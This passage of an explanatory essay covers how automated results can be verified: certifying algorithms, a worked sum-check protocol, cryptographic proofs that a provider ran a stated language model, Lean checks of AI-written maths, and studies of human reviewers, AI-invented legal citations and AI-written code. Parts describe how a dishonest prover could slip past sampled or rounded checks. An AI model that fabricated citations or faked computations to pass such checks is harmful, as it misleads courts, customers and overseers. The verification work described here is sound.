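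According to The Markup, Heimdahl and Matthews estimated that software contains six flaws per 1,000 lines on average. At that rate, TrueAllele would contain 1,020. The estimate is a reason to examine the code, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong, since many flaws affect only features such as menus or error messages. Bove rejected the estimate because the defence had not connected the average to the evidence in the case.

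A court can get some idea of how thorough a review was by having two people read the code separately. Suppose the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reader caught half of the faults the first found. If the second reader's 10 faults are also about half of all the faults, the code has about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both readers will tend to find the faults that are easy to spot.

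### When the behaviour isn't in the code

This kind of reading works much less well for neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. A programmer writes the code that trains the network, but the network's behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that nobody wrote. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit the training examples well.

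A much simpler program shows the problem. Suppose a lender's code calculates

score = a × income in thousands + b × years at current address

and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant earning 30,000 has lived at the same address for 12 years. If training sets a at 1 and b at 2, she scores 54 and gets the loan. If it sets a at 1.5 and b at 0, she scores 45 and doesn't. The code is the same in both cases. With two parameters, a reader can still see what the system rewards, but this becomes impossible as the number grows. A programmer can run Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, with about 700 lines of code. That is 70 hours' reading at Perlin's speed. The smallest version has 7 billion parameters, and looking at one every second would take over 220 years without explaining what any of them does.

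The ordinary code around the network is still worth reading because it prepares the input and decides what to do with the output, and mistakes there can be serious. If the lender trained its system on annual income and the live program supplies monthly income, every applicant will appear to earn a twelfth of their real income. A reviewer can also check whether the lender is using the model it tested by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and live parameter files. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

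The training data and records can show gaps that are not visible in the parameters. If a face-matching system learned from 100,000 photographs and only 200 of them show people over 70, its results for older suspects need separate testing. Researchers can also examine which internal parts of a network become active for a given input, but so far this explains only some of what large models do. Changing one fact at a time and running the model again is often more practical, and it is close to the explanation that the EU court had in mind. A loan applicant may learn, for example, that she would have been accepted with two more years at her address. This explains the model's behaviour in her case but provides little information about its results for other applicants.

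## Results that come with a proof of correct computation

Someone who can't understand a program's code, or the billions of numbers in a neural network, may still be able to check its answer if the program supplies evidence for it. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives 83 and 97 as its factors. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying 83 by 97, even if the program is secret, is badly written or found the factors by guessing.

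### Certifying algorithms

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns each answer with a witness, which is evidence that this particular answer is correct. A separate program, the checker, takes the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct. For example, if the answer is that 8,051 is not prime, the witness can be its factors, 83 and 97, which the checker multiplies to confirm that they give 8,051.

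Some negative answers have witnesses too. Suppose a wedding planner wants to seat the guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. If the program's answer is yes, the witness is a seating plan. If the answer is no, the witness can be a ring of five guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number.

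According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), the developers of a library of programs for such network problems rewrote all of its algorithms in this way around 1995. A wrong answer now goes unnoticed only if the checker also misses the invalid witness. This is a better safeguard than a second program that solves the same problem. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases, whereas a checker has a much easier task. To check a seating plan, for example, it only has to go down the list of quarrels. The library's developers thought their checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were correct. The 2013 framework adds machine-checked proofs of the checkers' correctness.

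A witness for a probability is harder to find because the answer from a Bayesian network may depend on a sum of a billion products, and seeing a thousand of them proves nothing about the rest.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which dates from 1992, solves this problem with an interactive proof, in which a weak program (the checker) questions a powerful one that nobody has to trust (the prover). Thaler, Roberts and colleagues (2012) explain in *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* that an honest prover must be able to convince the checker, and that the checker must catch a dishonest prover with high probability.

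The protocol works on polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. Probability tables are easy to turn into polynomials. In the jury network, a previous conviction has a probability of 0.1 for a guilty person and 0.0001 for an innocent one. If g is 1 for guilt and 0 for innocence, the formula 0.1g + 0.0001(1 − g) gives both entries. Multiplying the formulas for all the tables gives a single polynomial, and adding up its values for every combination of 0s and 1s gives the total used in Bayes' theorem. To catch errors, the checker also uses values at other numbers, such as 0.3997 at g = 4, even though these aren't probabilities of anything.

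A small example is f(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The four combinations of 0 and 1 give 3, 3, 5 and 6, so the sum is 17. The prover claims this total, and the checker confirms it without adding up the four values:

1. The prover adds up f over y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the result, 5X + 6. The checker tries X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 6 + 11 = 17, as claimed.
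2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 4, and works out 5 × 4 + 6 = 26. The prover now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends f(4, Y), which is 11 + 4Y. The checker tries 0 and 1 and gets 11 + 15 = 26.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and gets 11 + 4 × 7 = 39. It then works out f(4, 7) for itself. This is 8 + 28 + 3 = 39, so it accepts the claim.

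Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 18. It can't send the true formula, 5X + 6, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17. It sends 6X + 6 instead, which gives 6 + 12 = 18. The checker picks X = 4 and gets 30. The true value is 26, so the prover needs another false formula, such as 11 + 8Y, which gives 11 + 19 = 30. The checker picks Y = 7 and gets 67. But f(4, 7) is 39, so the checker rejects the claim.

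The prover would have gone undetected if the checker had picked 0 in the first round, because 6X + 6 and 5X + 6 are equal there and the prover could have answered correctly from then on. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so the prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, and at most 2 in 101, or about 2%, overall. The checker must accept only straight lines, since a curve could meet the true line in many places. It must also keep each random number secret until the prover has committed to its line for that round.

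*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) gives the general rule that the chance of a false claim escaping detection is at most nd/p, where n is the number of variables, d is the degree of the polynomial (1 for straight lines, 2 if squares appear, and so on), and p is the size of the number system, which is 101 in this example. Choosing a larger prime makes the chance as small as needed.

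The modulus also has to be larger than any total that could occur. Modulo 101, the numbers 17 and 118 are the same, so a prover could claim a sum of 118 instead of 17 and pass every check. In the damp wall of 900 tiles, if every table entry has two decimal places, the exact total can have 1,800 decimal places, so the modulus needs just over 1,800 digits, which computers can handle. The checker would go through at most 900 short messages and evaluate 900 small formulas at the end. That is very little work compared with the calculation itself, whose largest table has about a billion entries. The prover still has to do that calculation, so the protocol only makes the inference easier to check.

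Later protocols extend the method from a single sum to any calculation made up of layers of additions and multiplications. The prover starts with a claim about the output, and each round replaces a claim about one layer with a claim about the layer before it, until the remaining claim is about the input, which the checker already has. In 2012 Thaler and colleagues ran such a protocol on graphics chips and found that the server took 100 to 500 times as long as computing the answer without a proof.

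### Language models as provers

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (November 2026), Shu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether AI agents (language models that can write and run programs) can act as provers. They built 100 cases from 15 families of problems, gave them to ten models, and used a program to check every proof.

In 36 cases, the agent had to find a certificate and send it in one message. Another 40 required several rounds of questions and answers with a checker. For example, the agent might have to prove that two networks differ in more than the names of their points. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the names of its points and asks which network it was. A capable agent can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and its chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is about 1 in 8 million. The other 24 cases used existing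 tools for checking mathematical proofs and software.

| Average cases solved over three runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| One-message certificates (36) | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Conversations over several rounds (40) | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Existing proof tools (24) | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All (100) | 62.0 | 41.3 |

The agents often failed for practical reasons. In the conversation tasks, Terra made mistakes with the protocol or its tools in 45% of its runs, and Sol in 17.5%. Terra solved 9 of these tasks without help and 14 with practical advice, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time for the final answer. General hints about the method did not change the total, but explaining how the case had been built and giving a strategy for solving it raised the total to 22. The ability to run programs mattered even more. Sol solved 12 of 18 certificate tasks with tools and 2 without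 them.

These scores don't show how often agents could prove ordinary results, because the researchers kept only cases that Sol could solve within ten minutes when given the hidden structure and that at least one weaker model failed. Every case also concerned a true statement, so the benchmark did not test whether an agent could trick the checker. These failures are fairly harmless for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because an agent that cannot produce a valid proof leaves them with an unproved answer, not a false one that looks proved.

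### Proofs with rounded numbers

Most scientific software, including neural networks, uses floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. An honest prover's figures will then be slightly off, so the checker has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest prover can exploit that allowance. With ordinary numbers, the false line 6X + 6 and the true line 5X + 6 differ by X. If the checker picks X = 0.001, the difference is only 0.001, which may look like rounding.

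*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) describes a protocol in which both the prover and the checker may round. It has two error tolerances. If the claimed answer is within the smaller tolerance of the exact result, an honest prover always convinces the checker. If the answer is off by more than the larger tolerance, the checker rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does. The protocol guarantees nothing for answers in between.

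The checker draws its random numbers from the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane, where the researchers can limit how often a large error looks small by chance. They also work backwards from the final check to set the tolerances, so that an unacceptable error in the answer is very likely to stay above the tolerance at every step. For a calculation with S additions and multiplications, the prover can produce its messages in roughly S × log S operations once it has the intermediate results.

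The number of digits that is enough for the proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so an honest prover working on a deep calculation may have to be far more accurate than the guarantee the user gets. These results are theorems about how the work grows, not timings of a working program. The guarantee is still closer to what users want than an exact proof about a rounded calculation, because it is about how far the result is from the true answer.

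### Proofs that a model produced an output

A customer who pays for answers from a large language model can't see which model wrote them, so the provider could substitute a smaller one to save money. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes all the model's parameters. It then runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so that the same input always gives the same output. Finally, it uses sum-checks to prove that each layer's results follow from those of the layer before.

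The prover calculates each random number from a fingerprint of its own earlier messages, without any exchange with the customer. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, lets anyone check the finished proof later. But it also lets a dishonest prover make as many attempts as it likes in private, so a 2% chance of escaping detection on each attempt would make the proof useless. Solberg gives this chance as 1 in 2¹⁰³ for Sable's interactive proof.

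Garvía Bosshard and colleagues report that one published description of the transformation left certain values out of the fingerprint, which made several programs vulnerable. A prover that can change part of its claim after learning the "random" number can end up with a number at which its false formula is right. Their machine-checked proof that sum-check is secure covers the protocol but not the programs that companies build from it.

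Sable proved the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on one graphics chip. This took 92.5 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number version of the model, and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof for the shorter text was about 141 megabytes, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core.

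Solberg found that the whole-number model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The practical loss may be smaller than this suggests, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad set of exam questions. Each proof also reveals a little about the parameters, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. Sable is therefore meant for models whose parameters are public. An auditor with the right chip could rerun such a model in about two seconds, so a proof is more useful to someone without one.

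Anthropic's FlashProve keeps a model's parameters secret. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with it, FlashProve has proved results from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. But by default each proof covers only one token of the reply, and FlashProve does not check the random sampling normally used to choose each token.

Song (2026), an independent researcher, objects in *FlashProve-Next* that systems like these prove the computation of a substitute for the model that providers actually run. Song's method leaves the original model unchanged and checks random samples of its computation. If half of the computation is incorrect, each sample has a 1 in 2 chance of missing it, and the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ private attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion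 of passing the check.

A provider can still pass the check while falsifying just under half of the computation every time. Lowering this limit to 10% takes 691 samples in each of three groups, instead of 105. Song lists other things the proof does not cover, including small changes to the output and whether information from outside tools is true. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes sampling further by revealing only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, an older system that proves the entire calculation.

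| System | Model proved | Proving speed | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 seconds for one inference | The entire inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Every token of the reply, in a whole-number version of the model |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | By default one token, in a whole-number version |
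| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 seconds for one proof | Random samples of the original computation |

The speeds can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different chips and cover different amounts of work. They do show that proofs for models of a useful size now take minutes, which makes them practical for occasional audits but not for every message. None of these proofs shows that a reply is true. A reply that cites an invented court case can still have a valid proof, because the proof only confirms that the model produced that reply.

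### Proof assistants and the 722 manuscripts

Proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical arguments. A person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program checks every step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that the company is sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about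 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that one of the three had a sign error that invalidated its argument and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

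Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total. The true share with errors could well be higher, because few people can have read hundreds of difficult papers in the first days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the majority without a Lean proof. This distinction seems right, because a reader can rely on the formally checked results after reading their statements, but has to treat the others like any unreviewed paper. OpenAI did better with an earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which its model formalised the argument for every result.

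Reading the theorem's statement is still essential, because Lean accepts whatever definitions the writer gives it. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and defines an even number as one that equals 2 × k, but forgets to require that k be a whole number. If k can be a fraction, every number counts as even. Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Lean also lets writers leave a step unproved by using the placeholder "sorry", so the reader has to check that none remain.

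A proof can be sound and still not match the document that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem by a different argument, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have found two proofs. The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the result is true, but a mathematician who wants to build on a step in the paper has no assurance that anyone has checked that step.

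Software has a similar gap between what is proved and what is used. Solberg notes that Anthropic used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but only tested the programs that implement it.

### A DNA likelihood ratio with a proof attached

If a laboratory reported a likelihood ratio of 2 million with a cryptographic proof attached, the proof would establish that a specific version of the program, identified by its fingerprint, printed 2,000,000 when run on a specific data file with specific settings and a specific random seed. That would rule out a wrong version, a changed setting or a figure left on the screen from the previous case. In *Pickett*, the fingerprint would have shown whether the laboratory had run a version that the validation studies covered.

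The same proof would have certified the results of New York's FST, because its undocumented function was part of the program. Finding that function requires a separate proof that the code computes the published formulas. The developers would have to write the formulas in a language like Lean and prove that the program follows them for every input. They could not have completed this proof for FST, because the function contradicted the published method. Of the six links that a result depends on, the two proofs together would cover the code, the version and settings, and the operation, but not the method, the input data or the reading of the output.

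Each of those three can change the result completely. If a technician swapped two tubes, the proof would still be valid, even though the program had analysed the wrong person's blood. A laboratory could prevent later tampering by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the measurements as soon as the instrument produced them, but this would not reveal the earlier swap. The proof would also be valid if the analyst had entered the wrong number of contributors, or if the program compared the suspect with an unrelated stranger when the defence blamed his brother.

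A proof could cover every step of a Markov chain used for random sampling, but a chain that got stuck would also have a valid proof. And if the laboratory chose the random seed, it could run the program with many seeds and attach a proof to the result it liked best. The seed should therefore come from someone else or from a rule fixed in advance. Sable deals with the same problem by using a number from the customer.

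Rounding also needs some care. Converting a DNA program to whole-number arithmetic, as Sable does with language models, would create a new program that needed its own validation. The proof could instead show that the answer is close to the exact one, but the tolerance has to suit the quantity. An error of 1 is trivial in a ratio of 2 million but decisive in a ratio of 0.2. It would be better to prove that the ratio's logarithm is close to the exact value, because a tolerance of 0.01 in the base-10 logarithm allows an error of about 2% in the ratio, whatever its size.

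If the defence has a working copy of the program, it can rerun the case with the same data, settings and seed, which checks much the same thing as a proof of execution with far less computation. A proof is more useful when the vendor won't hand over a copy, because a system like FlashProve can prove, without revealing the program, that it produced the result. Vendors might then offer proofs instead of access. A court should be wary of this, because a defendant who gets only a proof for his own case cannot run the program on mixtures like his to see how often it is wrong.

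## What people catch when they review automated results

Most automated results come without a proof. The usual safeguard is a person who reviews the result before anyone acts on it, and several laws require such a review. The protection this gives depends on how many wrong results the reviewer notices, which researchers can measure by planting errors.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

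An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so having a bank employee involved was not enough to avoid the rule.

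The United Kingdom took a more permissive approach in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and offers human intervention on request. It keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

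Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits, to build them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

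These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

None of these laws specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British data protection authorities look at how often reviewers disagree with the system, and may treat a decision as solely automated if reviewers rarely disagree. This is a poor measure because an official who accepts 98 results out of 100 may have stopped reading them, or the system may be right 98% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which results are wrong.

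### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments with known errors come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that is still widely cited. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

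The suggestions came from the researchers, although the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. A real product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many mammograms the radiologists would have misread without any suggestion.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors' first-choice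 diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors with error-free recommendations.

That gap is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors with flawed advice got about 62% of the other three right. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who avoided the planted errors may never have read them.

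A doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this in a randomised study, using errors that the AI program made by itself. The program suggested a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some of the doctors saw it. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was visible (57%) and 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%).

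On these figures, most of what looked like over-reliance was ordinary error on hard cases. The remaining difference of about 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Studies that count every shared mistake as automation bias will therefore exaggerate it, perhaps by a lot.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes wrong advice persuasive. They asked 46 doctors to answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

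In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the system was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the convincing sources were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may also have been harder to spot. Still, the results suggest that adding sources to an answer can make a reviewer less careful when the answer is wrong.

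### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

His argument begins with evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow some bad advice and also overrule good advice. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. If reviewers cannot do what the rules require, the rules reassure the public without making the system safer. An agency can then adopt a program that it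 could not have defended without human review.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required judges to use their own discretion and not let the score determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

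He also thinks that these rules shift blame to the people with the least power. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers who had used it. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had decided to use the system.

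Green would require an agency to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

The first part of his argument seems too strong. Doctors in the recent trials resisted a good deal of wrong advice, and the figure of 62% in Pakistan is far from zero. But his conclusion about legitimacy does not require reviewers to be useless. Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions a year and 10% are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 4,000 people still get a wrong decision. A legislature that assumed review would catch nearly everything has then approved a system it might otherwise have rejected.

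### Evidence that review can work

Reviewers do best when they can examine the original evidence themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The program was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 readings, while 477 diagnoses that were wrong without AI were right with it.

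This is encouraging, because a program that is wrong only 2% of the time might make people careless. But the pathologists were specialists who knew they were in a trial, and some may have misread the same difficult cases without the program's help. So the 12 readings do not mean that the pathologists caught the other 108 errors.

Green himself cites a study of real work that supports review. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) evaluated a program used in child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The program shows a risk score to staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect, and the staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though overruling the program could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's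 records.

### Michigan removes the reviewer

Michigan's unemployment agency showed what can happen without such staff. In October 2013 it introduced a program called MiDAS, which compared claimants' and employers' reports and could issue a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The program sent the claimant a questionnaire and could issue the finding automatically if no answer came within ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. Like Robodebt, the program sometimes relied on averaged earnings.

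The penalty for fraud was four times the amount in question, plus interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the program made 40,195 fraud findings on its own. The agency first reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of all the automatic findings, or about 34,000, were wrong.

The same review covered 22,589 findings in which an employee played some part, and 44% were wrong. This suggests that even limited human involvement removed many false accusations, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. The error rate also supports Green, because a process that included an employee still wrongly accused people of fraud in nearly half of the cases. An employee who sees only the program's finding and an unanswered questionnaire has little reason to doubt either.

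The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015. It settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million later that year, nine years after the program started.

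### Lawyers who don't look up their cases

In Michigan, a proper check required gathering wage records and talking to people. Looking up whether a court case exists is much easier, yet lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases an AI tool invented.

Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, requires lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output as far as the tool and the task demand. According to Williams, a model rule that New York judges can adopt has, since June 2026, required anyone who files a document made with AI, including people without a lawyer, to "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases.

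In June 2025, the High Court in England ruled on two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, in which lawyers had cited cases that did not exist. In *Ayinde*, a barrister in a claim against a London council had cited five such cases, although she denied using AI tools to find them. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It listed penalties from a public reprimand to a referral to the police, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that guidance was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures to make sure people followed it.

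Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions that involve invented material. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Williams gives a figure of 2,293 in 2026. The true number of invented citations must be higher, because the database includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about.

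Penalties have become heavier in the worst cases. In 2023, a New York judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an early case, $5,000. In February 2026, another New York judge entered a default judgment in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, so the client lost because of his lawyer's conduct. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one of the lawyer's briefs did not exist. When the court asked the lawyer to explain, he filed a response with another false citation. In October, the court ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

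Looking up all 60 cases at three minutes each would have taken three hours. A random sample of ten would have had a 95% chance of including at least one invented case. The lawyer instead put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

It is hard to tell whether sanctions have reduced the problem of invented cases in court filings, because both the number of such filings and the use of AI have risen steeply. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases could therefore have fallen while the total rose. Sanctions clearly don't deter everyone. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York plaintiff who kept filing motions with invented cases after a court had imposed a fine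 and restricted further filings. Even the plaintiff's brief opposing further sanctions contained some.

The rules have changed more visibly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a Florida rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Filers can sign without checking, so the rule will work only if courts check some of the filings.

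Lawyers most likely skip such an easy check because skipping it usually does no harm. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that draw on real databases still gave fabricated or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer using such a tool gets a sound answer most of the time, and each sound answer makes the next check seem less necessary. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were also less critical of answers that came with a convincing source, and an invented citation looks like one.

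### Programmers with twice as much to review

Software companies have long relied on review by colleagues. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and somebody else normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. AI tools can now write changes much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

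The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
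| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number of reviews with a comment also rose, from roughly 39 to 65 on the same scale. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

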